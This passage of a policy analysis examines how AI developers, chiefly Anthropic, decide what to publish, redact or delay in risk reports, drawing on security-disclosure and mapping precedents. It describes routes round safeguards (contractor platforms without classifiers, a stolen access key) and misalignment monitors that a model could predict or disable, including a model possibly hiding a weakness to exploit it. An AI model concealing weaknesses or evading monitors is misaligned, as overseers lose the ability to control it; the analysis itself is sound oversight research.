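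Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything people had typed during the affected period and pick out harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

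This is fairly good evidence that nobody used the gap for a serious weapons project. Its strength depends on how much harmful material Claude Sonnet 5 missed, because staff read only what it flagged, apart from the red-teaming sample. A critic would want to know how many planted harmful examples the same search catches. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Mowshowitz is less reassured by short conversations in general, because a single exchange may substantially help someone who lacks only one piece of a project.

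Anthropic published its February risk report while the gap was still open. In August it wrote that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. It also said the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This warning may be the most useful part of the disclosure, since readers can apply it to every later rating.

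Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the gap itself after the February report came out. Even an expert could not have found it by reading that report. An unredacted copy would probably not have helped, because the company had not analysed the platforms at all.

Publishing the analysis let other people judge the gap for themselves. Mowshowitz concluded from it that if someone is reported to have got past the classifiers, there is a good chance they avoided them altogether rather than fooled them with a jailbreak. That could be a useful lesson for companies that spend most of their security testing effort on jailbreaks.

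Anthropic said it disclosed such failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps in their own systems. When The Next Web wrote about the report in August, no rival had published anything comparable about its safeguards. Some may have checked privately, but there is no evidence yet that the disclosure made another company's models safer.

The disclosure may also have helped attackers. Nobody could use the report to find an open route into Anthropic's own models, because the classifiers had been off until April and the report came out in August. But attackers did learn that the firms that recruit contractors can be a way around a developer's safeguards, and that might still work elsewhere. Anthropic reported a related incident in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos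 Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, running without the blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic closed that route the day it learned of it, so in both cases it published after the repair.

### What experts could do in private

For finding errors, private expert review could largely replace public checking, with better information and less risk. A private reviewer could have asked OpenAI for the missing expert scores, or Anthropic for its marking scheme. METR, which saw non-public material, judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic learned of the stolen key from an outside tip, which didn't require a published report.

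Private review works less well when nobody thinks to invite a useful critic. Righetti chose his own subject, and the creator of BioLP-bench qualified the comparison without being asked. A company might have picked both as reviewers, but it might also have preferred people less likely to object. Rival experts can also test each other's criticisms when they can all see the same evidence. The US AI Safety Institute's results, for example, provided a test of Righetti's suggestion about software. Most of the numbers these critics wanted, such as an expert average or the range of a score, would have been safe to publish.

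Anthropic could have warned other developers about contractor platforms in a confidential message, with more technical detail than it would put in a report. But a confidential message reaches only the companies that receive it. Customers and governments wouldn't know about the warning, so they couldn't ask a company whether it had acted on it.

A hospital or bank choosing between models can't run weapons tests and has little use for the details of a jailbreak. It needs ratings it can compare and some reason to believe them, perhaps a statement from a reviewer it trusts. Even full publication has so far given such buyers little help. Ho and Berg found that outsiders rarely know how one company's model would do on another company's test, except on public benchmarks that have become too easy.

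Voters and their representatives depend most on publication. In August 2026, Rep. Casar's office announced a demand for information from Anthropic about security incidents the company had disclosed. In a follow-up letter, Casar listed questions that he said Anthropic had not fully answered, including which models and what period its review of 141,006 test runs had covered, and whether the three incidents it had found were the only ones. These incidents involved models acting on their own rather than misuse, but a legislator could question a company about its classifiers in the same way. If Anthropic had answered Casar in a confidential briefing, his constituents could not have judged the answers or what he did about them.

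The revised rating would also be of little use if it were kept private. Readers can see that Anthropic was too confident in February by comparing its "very low" rating with the "low" that replaced it in August, and they can treat the next "very low" with more caution. For this they need both ratings and a general account of what went wrong, but not the names of the vendors with the weakest screening.

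## Rules for deciding what to publish, summarise, delay or withhold

A company that wants to publish the useful parts of a misuse analysis and withhold the dangerous parts has to tell them apart. Computer security specialists and government mapmakers had the same problem long before AI developers did, and some of their rules are more exact than any yet written for AI.

### Whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders more

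Computer security experts say there is no security through obscurity, because outsiders who can study a system will find its flaws and help to fix them. Soldiers and spies prefer a slogan from the Second World War, "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the American law professor Peter Swire tried to work out when each slogan is right.

His model has two inputs. One is how much a disclosure would help attackers, mainly by pointing out a weakness they would otherwise have missed. The other is how much it would help defenders, by teaching them to fix the weakness or by alerting more of them to it. Together they give four cases.

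| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: disclosure changes little | Open source: disclose |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: keep secret | Information sharing: tell chosen defenders |

The security blog Shostack + Friends noted in *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) that the model's inputs are only "high" or "low". The model therefore can't settle a case where both effects are large and nobody can reach the defenders privately.

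Swire argues that secrecy works best against a first attack, and poorly against attackers who can easily probe a defence many times and learn from each attempt. Firewalls and mass-market software are easy to probe, whereas a military base usually isn't. A chatbot's classifier is more like the firewall, since anyone with an account can keep sending it requests. The rules for vetting laboratories are more like the base, because an impostor may get only one or two applications before someone becomes suspicious. By Swire's reasoning, a company has less to gain from hiding how its classifier behaves than from hiding how its staff check documents. If it closes accounts after a few blocked requests, though, probing becomes harder and secrecy about the classifier becomes more useful.

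Swire argues that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, no channel reaches only the friendly ones, and nobody can order them to act. This describes hospitals that need to prepare for AI-assisted break-ins, but not a developer repairing a classifier, because the developer already knows about the flaw and is the only one who can fix it. Rivals' classifiers may have the same flaw, but there are few enough rivals to warn privately.

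Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe applied the same comparison to AI research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019). Their factors include whether an adequate defence is possible and whether other people would discover the knowledge independently. They warn against assuming that the customs for disclosing software flaws suit AI research. A software company can send its customers a patch, but nobody can patch the human immune system against a new pathogen, so a disclosure about biology may help attackers for years before defenders can use it. Their paper is about research papers, but both factors also apply to a misuse analysis. For example, if hobbyists are likely to find a jailbreak within a fortnight, secrecy probably gains the company two weeks at most.

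### Useful to an attacker and available nowhere else

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies hurriedly removed maps and other geographic data from their websites. Two of them, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Geological Survey, asked the research institute RAND how to decide which data were really sensitive. Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004), in *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, summarise the answer as three filters:

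1. Usefulness: would the information help someone choose a target or plan an attack?
2. Uniqueness: could an attacker get it from another source, or by going to look?
3. Benefits and costs: how much security would a restriction add, and what would the public lose?

An agency should restrict a dataset only if the information is useful, hard to get elsewhere, and dangerous enough to outweigh the public's loss of access. The researchers admit that officials can often make only a rough estimate of that loss.

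The full study, RAND's *Mapping the Risks*, applied the first two filters to 629 federal datasets, chosen because they seemed most likely to contain sensitive information. RAND's mapping specialists first judged the datasets without considering what attackers need, and thought 493 (78%) might contain useful information. They then reviewed the data with colleagues who had studied how attackers would plan, and together they found nothing essential to an attack. They rated 36 datasets (5.7%) as potentially useful but not necessary. After allowing for other sources, they found that only four (0.6%) still seemed both useful and hard to replace.

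One of the datasets that failed was a government web page about Houchin, an oil platform off the Californian coast. It gave the platform's location, the depth of the water and a photograph. Nautical charts also show the location so that ships can avoid it. A diving magazine described the swimming conditions around the platform, and an episode of a television series took place entirely on board and showed several areas in detail.

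By then, agencies had withdrawn 39 of the datasets, including all four that RAND considered potentially significant. RAND ranked the other 35 lower. It allowed that the withdrawals may have been prudent in the aftermath of the attacks, but advised the agencies to reconsider.

These counts depend on expert judgement, and the researchers couldn't open two of the four significant datasets, which were password-protected. They also left out the danger of someone combining several harmless datasets into a harmful one. The percentages don't carry over to AI, because anyone can visit a bridge or look at it from a distance, but the only written account of an unrepaired flaw in a classifier may be the developer's own.

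The fall from 78% to under 6% is still a useful warning. The mapping specialists knew the data, but they suspected most of it before they had asked what an attacker would do with it. A company that leaves redaction to its lawyers or communications staff may make the same mistake. It would do better to have each passage read by people who understand weapons or computer intrusion, along with someone who knows what is already public.

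Withholding information can harm the public more than it seems. One dataset that RAND rated very low in significance was the Toxics Release Inventory, the US government's list of toxic chemicals that industrial plants release. Campaigners used it to press companies to reduce their emissions, and the publicity led many companies to do so. If the government had withheld the list, those companies would have had less reason to cut their emissions.

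### Changing a passage before withholding it

The Federal Geographic Data Committee, which coordinates mapping across American agencies, drew on RAND's work for a 14-step flowchart in its *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data* (2005). An organisation first checks whether it produced the data itself. If not, it follows the producer's instructions. If so, it starts a written record of its decisions and asks RAND's three questions in order. The data stay public unless all three answers support protecting them.

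Before it considers withholding the data, the organisation asks whether it could change them so that the risk falls and the public can still use them. It might give a yearly average instead of a daily inventory, for example, or blur an aerial photograph. It then asks the three questions again about the changed version. It considers restricting access only if no change would work, and only if it has the legal authority or can obtain permission. An organisation that restricts data also decides who may still see them, such as police, fire services or researchers who promise to protect them.

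The guidelines forbid adding false information to the data and require a record of each change. They define "redact" as removing information and indicating that it was removed, which rules out silent omission. They also note that blurring part of a photograph may draw attention to the place the blur was meant to protect.

The preference for changing data suggests a better way to edit the invented classifier result. The marked redaction removed the whole sentence about requests spread over several conversations, including the figure of 35 out of 100. The company could have written instead:

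> Against a second method, which we do not describe, the classifier stopped 35 of 100 harmful requests.

The new sentence gives critics the figure they need to dispute a rating of "moderate". An attacker who reads it learns that some method works about two times in three, but still has to find that method. The company would check the new sentence as carefully as the old one, since the figure alone might encourage people to look for the method.

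Changing the data doesn't always help. The FGDC guidelines describe two sites, one storing 50,000 pounds of a hazardous chemical and the other 20 pounds. An attacker could use the quantities to choose a site, but neighbours need them to judge how worried to be. The guidelines ask whether saying only that the chemical is present would be enough, but don't answer. A large uplift figure for a biological weapon raises the same difficulty, because its size matters to every reader.

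The committee also cautions that security advisers may overestimate the danger and are unlikely to know all the other sources of the same information. Because an organisation gains little by hiding something that another publishes, the committee recommends that holders of similar data consult each other. If two AI companies discover the same jailbreak, it stays secret only if both withhold it.

### Rules written for AI reports

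McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM standard lists what a reader needs to judge a test, so comparing a published test with the list shows what is missing. RAND's filters would let a developer publish most of the items, such as the number of questions and the human scores. The most likely exception is the sample question, which a developer could often replace with a harmless one of the same type and difficulty. A checklist like this doesn't settle how to weigh a dangerous detail, but it reveals omissions, which the developer can then explain.

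The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers are levels of detail for reporting biological tests. The right level depends on how serious the result is and how sensitive the details are, so a developer may withhold more once a model has crossed a danger threshold.

Using the result in this way can conflict with RAND's approach. Suppose a model crosses the threshold, and its report includes the experts' average score, the number of questions and a working method for bypassing the safeguards. RAND's filters would allow publication of the first two and probably not the third. A developer who treated the crossed threshold as a reason to say little could withhold all three, although crossing it doesn't make the first two more useful to an attacker. A crossed threshold is a good reason to examine each passage more closely, but the decision to withhold a passage should still depend on what it contains.

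A more recent proposal concerns models that companies use internally, for instance to write code or help train their successors. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, consider four kinds of information: what the models can do, how staff use them, what safety measures apply and how the company governs them. For each, they list the benefits and risks of disclosure, and ways to reduce the risks. They usually recommend giving the public a general summary and giving regulators or trusted evaluators the sensitive details.

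They would let the company publish a description of how it trains a model to behave well, since this generally reveals no particular weakness. The company would share details of its monitoring and classifiers privately, since these might reveal one. The four disclosures they would put first include a description of the safety measures in place and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. Outsiders can learn a good deal from that share about how careful the company is, and it is of little use to an attacker.

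Charnock and colleagues count security, commercial secrets and bad publicity among the risks of disclosure. Swire's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* separates security motives from competitive ones, and a developer's rule should do the same, with a separate entry for each reason. Charnock and colleagues also accept that companies will decide for themselves what to make public until the risks are clearer, so the company with the most to lose from an embarrassing passage would also judge whether it was dangerous.

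Misuse analyses raise a problem that the mapping rules did not need to consider. An agency deciding whether to release a map already has the map, but a misuse analysis exists only if the company chooses to do it. Pressure to publish might discourage a company from examining itself closely, in case it finds something it would have to disclose, so a rule requiring it to publish every finding could lead to fewer findings.

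### A simple inequality for one passage

All these rules weigh the good that readers could do with a passage against the harm that attackers could do with it. For a single passage, the comparison is: publish if

q × D > r × H

Here q is the probability that publication leads to a safety improvement that would not otherwise have happened, for example because a reader finds an error or puts pressure on the company. D is the average harm such an improvement would prevent. r is the probability that publication leads to a successful attack that would not otherwise have happened, and H is the harm from that attack. The left side is the expected harm prevented by outside scrutiny, and the right side is the expected harm added by helping attackers.

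The condition "would not otherwise have happened" serves the same purpose as RAND's test of uniqueness. An error that a confidential reviewer would have caught anyway doesn't count towards q, and a trick that attackers would soon have found by themselves adds little to r.

Suppose the attack is a hospital break-in that does $50 million of damage, and that a typical safety improvement prevents $20 million. The table applies the inequality to three passages, and all the numbers in it are invented.

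| Passage | q | Harm prevented (q × $20m) | r | Harm added (r × $50m) | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uplift score: 40% of novices broke in with the model and 10% without it | 5% | $1.0m | 0.2% | $0.1m | Publish |
| Repaired weakness: the classifier used to miss requests spread over several conversations | 4% | $0.8m | 1% | $0.5m | Publish |
| Unrepaired weakness: the classifier still misses them | 10% | $2.0m | 20% | $10.0m | Withhold |

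Publishing the uplift score gives critics something to check and does little for attackers beyond encouraging them. Attackers can no longer use the repaired weakness against this company, but they might be able to use it against another. Publishing the unrepaired weakness is the most likely of the three to prompt an improvement, since an embarrassed company may hurry to fix it, but it also helps attackers far more.

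If several rivals have the same flaw in their classifiers and need months to fix it, even though the company has warned them privately, the chance that publishing the repaired weakness causes an extra attack rises from 1% to 3%. Publishing would then add $1.5 million of harm and prevent only $0.8 million, so the verdict on that item changes to "withhold". The other two verdicts stay the same.

The second verdict is the most sensitive to r, because it changes once r passes 1.6%. Withholding the uplift score would make sense only if r rose tenfold, to 2%. The verdict on the unrepaired weakness would change only if r fell from 20% to below 4%. People who disagree about the exact figures could therefore still agree about the first and third passages.

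A company can also compare versions of a passage. Suppose it publishes the failure rate for the unrepaired weakness but not the method, as in the rewritten sentence above. If this lowers q only to 8% but cuts r to 1%, this version prevents $1.6 million of harm and causes $0.5 million. That is better than withholding everything and much better than publishing everything, which is why the mapping guidelines call for trying changes first.

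Under the inequality, the severity of a weapon does not by itself decide whether to publish. If each attack did $50 billion of damage rather than $50 million, and each improvement prevented $20 billion rather than $20 million, both sides would grow a thousandfold and every decision would stay the same. Severity does matter when the two sides involve different harms, for example if a passage would help someone build a biological weapon while the scrutiny it attracts would mostly prevent fraud. It also matters if people want more protection from a rare catastrophe than a calculation based on average harm would give them.

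Nobody has measured these quantities for AI reports. Researchers could count the errors that outside critics find, but it would be hard to show how much harm the corrections prevented. Attackers seldom explain what they have read, though Zawahiri's message about biological weapons is a rare exception. A company that wants to withhold something can choose a large r, and a critic who wants to read it can choose a large q. Writing the numbers down at least shows where they disagree. Given the other figures above, a company that withholds its uplift score has to defend the claim that publishing it would cause an extra attack more than one time in fifty.

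### Delaying publication

A company can also delay publishing a passage, which suits information whose danger will fade. Publishing the unrepaired weakness in the table today would do $8 million more harm than good. Once the company has fixed the classifier, the figures for the repaired weakness apply, and publishing the same passage would do $0.3 million more good than harm.

The obvious time to release withheld details is after the flaw has been repaired, preferably once somebody has tested the repair. If other companies have the same flaw, the developer may need to wait until they have repaired it too. The developer can also publish once someone else has, because attackers then gain little from a second account. Other options are to publish when the affected model is retired, provided its successor doesn't use the same safeguard, or after a fixed period, such as the twelve months that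 the Frontier Model Forum suggests. Charnock and colleagues propose a short delay for information about how internal models relate to public ones, which auditors and regulators would see first. That delay is mostly meant to protect the company's plans from competitors.

Shostack + Friends (2013) suggested that organisations that disclose attacks on their own systems keep a random 20% to 50% of the attacks secret and disclose the others at random times after cleaning up. This would presumably make it harder for an intruder to conclude from silence that nobody had noticed him. An AI company could likewise vary its delays so that the date of a disclosure didn't reveal the date of a repair. Keeping a random share of its findings secret permanently would work less well, because readers couldn't tell whether a finding had been omitted at random or because it was embarrassing.

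Delaying a passage does harm even if it eventually appears, because customers choose a model, and officials decide whether to object to it, around the time of its release. If they learn six months later that the classifier stopped only 35 of 100 requests, it is too late to change those decisions. The company therefore needs to publish the overall rating at release, along with a notice that it has withheld something. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report on internal models every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Such reports would also be a good place to publish passages that no longer need to be secret.

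If the company promises to publish a withheld passage only after a repair, it controls the delay and can keep an awkward passage secret by never finishing the repair. A fixed publication date prevents this but may force the company to describe a weakness it has not yet fixed. The company could combine the two rules by publishing after the repair and setting a deadline of, say, twelve months. If the weakness remained at the deadline, the company would have to say so publicly, and an outsider who had read the passage would confirm that it was still dangerous.

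When anyone can download a model's weights, a fix is a poor trigger for publishing a delayed passage, because it may never reach every copy. The passage would have to wait until other people had made the method common knowledge or the model had become too outdated to be worth misusing.

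## What AI developers publish and redact

Anthropic marks where it has removed text from its risk reports. Readers can still see the surrounding text, so these marks are good evidence of what the company considers too dangerous to publish.

### Anthropic's redaction rule

In section 3.5 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, 8 July 2026), Anthropic promises to publish each risk report and to "aim to minimize redactions". It lists four grounds for removing text: legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Legal compliance covers export controls, national security restrictions and contracts, and intellectual property includes the details of how the company trains its models.

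Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, allowed redactions on the same four grounds but did not require Anthropic to disclose them. Version 3.4 added a requirement to disclose each redaction and an aim to give a brief reason. Anthropic notes in its list of changes that its February report already met the new disclosure standard. That report marks its redactions, though two of the notices give no reason.

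Anthropic has also changed which employees receive the unredacted report. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance received it. Now at least 200 employees do, and the rest of the staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some information may be important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

The number of employees who can read the full report matters to outsiders, because those employees are best placed to notice when the company has cut a passage from the public version without saying so. They can then complain through the company's internal reporting process, anonymously if they like.

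The rule also doesn't require the company to say how much it removed, so the footnote "Some content redacted here" could stand for half a sentence or three pages. And it applies only to text that was in the full version, so if the drafters describe a test vaguely from the start, they have nothing to redact or mark.

### The February 2026 report

Anthropic's February report has one chapter on known chemical and biological weapons and another on new ones. The table compares what the company published in those chapters and the related appendices with what it marked as removed.

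| Subject | Printed | Marked as removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uplift trial for known biological weapons | Score of 63% with Claude Opus 4 and 25% with only the internet; threshold of 2.8 times | Nothing |
| Other biological tests | Most of the scores, often with a human average or a threshold | Nothing |
| Exemptions from the classifiers | Up to 10,000 users at one life sciences company; any number of cleared users of a US government product; a few hundred others | Three passages, on vetting, on current exemptions and on the criteria for granting them |
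| Bug bounty | Up to $45,000 per jailbreak; over 100 active testers a month; eight forbidden questions to try | One passage |
| Threat intelligence | Vendors search the dark web for jailbreaks and leaked access keys | One passage |
| Jailbreaks found so far | All repaired except the latest; repairs slower than hoped | One passage |
| Ways an attacker might get sustained help | Seven of eight | All of the seventh and part of the sixth |
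| Protection of model weights | Ten controls | Part of one control |
| Changes to safeguards since 2025 | Four of five | The third |
| Section 4.5.2.8 | The number | The title and text |
| Appendix 7.7 | The number | The title and text |

The uplift trial gives the most informative result. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People who used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points, while people with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic reports an uplift of 2.53 times, just under the 2.8 times at which it would require its stricter safeguards. Every plan still contained critical failures.

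A model could reach this threshold, unlike the fivefold one that Ho and Berg criticised, because 2.8 times 25% is 70%. But 70% is within the margin of error (50% to 76%), so the trial does not establish whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. Readers can make this comparison only because the company published the margin as well as the score.

The trial also tested Claude Opus 4, an earlier model than the report's main subject, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic put the Opus 4 result in the Opus 4.6 column with a note that it had not repeated the trial. The company reserves such expensive trials for weaker models, since it already applies the stricter safeguards to everything at least as capable as Opus 4. This is a reasonable way to decide which safeguards a model needs, but it also means that nobody had an uplift figure to redact for the strongest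 Claude model then on sale.

### Where the redactions fall

The table contains twelve marked removals. At least eleven concern safeguards or ways around them, and the twelfth, appendix 7.7, is missing its title, so its subject is unknown. None are in the tables of test results. The chapter on new weapons fits this pattern. It has no marked removals, and there were no safeguards specific to new weapons, because Anthropic had not yet extended its classifiers to cover designing them.

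Three of the removals are about exemptions from the classifiers, but Anthropic marked no removals in its description of the classifiers themselves. This is roughly what Swire's model recommends, because outsiders can probe a classifier more easily than a vetting process. However, the description is so brief that it may never have contained much that an attacker would want.

Readers have almost no clue to what four of the removed passages said: section 4.5.2.8, appendix 7.7, the seventh way to get help and the third change to the safeguards. They might all concern one safeguard and the route it blocks, or they might be unrelated. Section 4.5.2.8 comes in a list of safeguards, so readers know that Anthropic has at least one it doesn't want to name. The table of contents skips from 4.5.2.7 to 4.5.2.9.

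Anthropic summarised what it knew about its models' abilities instead of publishing all of it. The table lists a score of 0.89 for "Virology Task 1" without giving the maximum score, the virus or the steps. In another trial, experts with PhDs tried to write a protocol for reconstructing a "challenging virus", which Anthropic also did not name. Their attempts averaged 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic considered 1.8 or more enough to rule out the danger.

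Leaving out the names of the viruses is easy to defend, because an attacker could learn from them where the model had been tested and where it did well. Other omissions are harder to explain, because an attacker could do very little with the missing numbers. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 beat the human average on all four laboratory benchmarks in a set, but doesn't give the scores. It also reports that in a trial on new biological workflows, some examples concerned some of the experts and none concerned all of them, but doesn't say how many examples or experts there were. None of these omissions has a notice, and the redaction rule requires one only if the full version contained the missing details.

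### Weaknesses that Anthropic left in

Some passages that Anthropic published look at least as useful to an attacker as an account of its bug bounty. The company admitted that it had not finished repairing the most recent jailbreak and said it had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring, which checks conversations afterwards with slower, more accurate classifiers. It said its security was not meant to withstand sophisticated insiders or the most capable state-backed hackers. It also disclosed that Claude Gov, its product for US government users with security clearances, ran without the blocking classifiers and that Anthropic did not monitor how people used it. It added that millions of people hold such clearances.

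Most of these admissions reveal a weakness but not how to exploit it. The admission about the unrepaired jailbreak resembles the rewritten sentence in the invented classifier example, except that it gives no failure rate. A spy agency probably already expects that a private company can't keep it out. The admission about Claude Gov is also of little use to most attackers, since they would first need a clearance and access to a secret network.

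The admission about new weapons carries more risk, because a well-funded team can learn from it which requests the classifiers were not designed to stop. In the same passage, Anthropic explained that wider blocking could hold back useful biological research, and that the company was unsure whether the benefit would outweigh that harm. A team with money and recent PhDs could also find the gap by asking the model questions. Publication saved such a team some time, but it also let scientists and officials dispute the company's choice.

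Anthropic was vaguer about how long it took to fix jailbreaks. In 2025 it had predicted that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or about 36 to 73 days a year. In February it knew of none in the previous six months or more. The jailbreaks it had found privately "took longer to remediate than we had hoped", but it didn't say how many days they took, so readers couldn't compare the delays with the forecast. An average repair time would tell an attacker who was thinking of buying a jailbreak roughly how long it would keep working, but it wouldn't help him obtain one, and critics need the figure to judge whether the safeguards are improving.

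### Whether readers can check the rating

In the chapter on new weapons, Anthropic rated the risk as low because it thought its models weren't capable enough, and it removed none of its evidence for this. In the chapter on known weapons, it conceded that its strongest models might already be able to significantly help people with basic technical training. It rated that risk "very low but not negligible" largely because of its safeguards, but nearly all the removals are in its account of those safeguards, so readers can't see some of the evidence most important to the rating.

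Anthropic considers eight ways an attacker might get sustained help from a model, such as using a public jailbreak, stealing a trusted customer's access key, or stealing the weights. It argues that each is unlikely or well defended, but it redacts the seventh, which makes the total risk hard for readers to estimate. Suppose a reader puts the chance that an attacker succeeds by each of the seven published ways at 0.1% a year, for a total of 0.7%. If the redacted way also has a 0.1% chance, the total is 0.8%, but if it has a 2% chance, the total is 2.7%. The only published information about how likely it is comes from Anthropic, which considers it less likely than the use of a public jailbreak.

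Anthropic may well be right to hide this route, especially if it hasn't been able to close it. It could still have published its estimate of how likely the route is, or said whether the route depends on deceiving staff, attacking computers or something else. Either would have given readers more information about the rating without explaining how to use the route.

The largest known error in the chapter was the gap in the classifiers on contractors' platforms. None of these notices covered it, and Anthropic had not yet discovered it. The gap had already lasted about nine months when Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it expected periods with its output classifiers down to be rare, and that it would treat any such period as worse than one in which universal jailbreaks were available.

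### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web. It was the first under the rule requiring disclosure of each redaction. The Axios article *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) focused on the higher rating for misalignment and on an internal model that the company does not plan to release. In the chapters on weapons, Anthropic was more open about a failed safeguard than it had been in February, but it had already fixed the failure.

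Anthropic gave far more detail about how it monitors its own models for signs of misalignment. By Mowshowitz's account, one monitor checks a quarter of the steps in which a model working through the most common coding tools might do something consequential, and 0.2% of some other traffic. A second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms. Anthropic has not published comparably exact figures on how often its biological classifiers fail.

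This difference fits the usual division between misuse and other kinds of harm, because a monitor is meant to catch a model rather than a person who might read the report. The fit is imperfect, though, because future models may be trained on published reports, and Mowshowitz expects them to know about the monitoring.

Anthropic appears to have withheld some details for that reason. It disclosed that the monitoring misses some activity in ways a model could in principle predict, and that there are simple ways to disable it. It had asked several models, including Mythos 5 and the unreleased one, to guess the most important weaknesses, and they did not mention these.

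The same method could help with redactions about misuse. Before removing a passage that describes a weakness, a developer could ask red-teamers who haven't read it to guess what it says. If most of them name the weakness within an hour, removing the passage protects very little. If none of them do, the developer has some evidence that an attacker would learn something new from it. The test has a flaw if the guessers are models, because a model might conceal a weakness it had found in order to exploit it.

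Mowshowitz thought the August report was moderately good news overall, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". A duty to mark redactions is supposed to make that presumption safer, but he could not verify the presumption from the public version. Outside critics can also face the company's choice about what to disclose. Mowshowitz suspected that Anthropic was wrong about the risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model, but wrote that he didn't especially want to discuss the details in public.

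The next risk report is due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027.

### Hazards outside the scope

Anthropic's February report contains no rating of the risk from cyberattacks and no redaction notice for one. Cyberattacks are outside the report's main threat models, and Anthropic lists its criteria for choosing those models in an appendix. It looks for harms that are both large and likely, a clear role for AI in causing them, and scenarios that make sense given history. It also gives weight to harms that arrive without early warning. Elsewhere, it argues that defences against biological weapons are harder to build than defences against computer attacks.

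Because Anthropic published these reasons, outsiders can dispute them. Mowshowitz finds it odd to exclude cyber risks "even now". He understands the argument that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks a company has to deal with the risk in practice. The August report gives his view some support, since, according to Axios, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating partly because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

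OpenAI rates cyber risk as a separate category. In September 2026 it rated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber, the level above "High". If a Claude model gained similar abilities, none of the misuse ratings in Anthropic's risk report would have to change. Readers would need to check the model's system card or the company's compliance documents to learn about them.

Chemical weapons are a less visible case. They appear in the titles of both weapons chapters in the February report, and Anthropic writes in its summary that evaluations show Opus 4.6 has "high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge", but all the results it prints are about biology. Anthropic explains that it prioritizes biological agents that could cause a pandemic, because a chemical attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to do comparable damage and the authorities could detect him along the way. This justifies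 running fewer chemical tests but not hiding their results. If Anthropic ran any, it would have helped to say where the results can be found.

The scope can also change between versions of the policy. Under version 3.0, a risk report had to cover any internal model that posed significantly more risk than the public ones in any of the company's risk categories, which included chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 requires this only when the extra risk comes from misalignment or automated research. A report therefore no longer has to cover an internal model that is unusually good at biology but otherwise unremarkable.

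This change has some justification, because outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach. But employees and contractors can reach internal models, and thieves may try to. Access can also spread beyond the people a company intends, as it did when contractors obtained a key to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic has also rewritten its threshold for new weapons. In February, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" a capable team. Since May, it has had to be able to substitute for the rare experts such a team would otherwise have to recruit. A model that halves the time the team's existing specialists need but can't replace the one they lack might have crossed the old threshold and not the new one. Mowshowitz thinks the new wording describes a sensible main scenario, but worries that the company will consider only that scenario.

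These choices can hide as much from the public as a security redaction would, but they aren't security redactions, and a security argument can't justify them. Developers can best protect readers by plainly listing what a report does not cover, the reason for each exclusion, and any document that covers it instead.

### Nuclear weapons

Anthropic used to refer to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together. In a footnote to its February report, the company explained that it had narrowed the analysis to chemical and biological risks because someone who wants a biological weapon may lack only knowledge, which a model can supply, whereas a nuclear weapon requires materials that are very hard to get. It added that it was "working closely with the Department of Energy" to make sure it was modelling nuclear risks properly. The department includes the National Nuclear Security Administration,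 which looks after the American nuclear stockpile.

The report has no nuclear test scores, no nuclear rating and no notice that the company removed either. Its treatment of nuclear weapons falls somewhere between excluding the topic and withholding results. Readers know that the topic is outside the report and that a government department is involved, but not whether the work with that department has produced any results, or whether those results were reassuring.

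Classification is the likeliest reason for the silence. If the government supplied secret test questions, Anthropic may have no choice about what it publishes.

Anthropic reasons that information helps an attacker less with nuclear weapons than with biological ones. Yet readers can see how much a model improved people's plans for a biological weapon, and nothing comparable for a nuclear one. How much is kept secret seems to depend more on the subject's legal status than on how much an AI model could add to the danger.

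A developer could probably still safely publish which models a government body had tested, the month of each test, and whether the results had led the developer to change a safeguard. These facts would not reveal any weapon physics, but they would at least let readers distinguish a model that had passed a test for nuclear risks from one that nobody had examined.

### Published cases of real misuse

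Anthropic published its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), a set of case studies of disrupted operations, a month after the August risk report. Similar reports had come out in March, August and November 2025. According to the radio station WDBO (2026), those involved included spyware vendors, "politically motivated individuals" and state-sponsored groups spreading propaganda. Some unnamed people had tried to use the models for research that could have led to biological weapons, and one request was for help making a virus more harmful.

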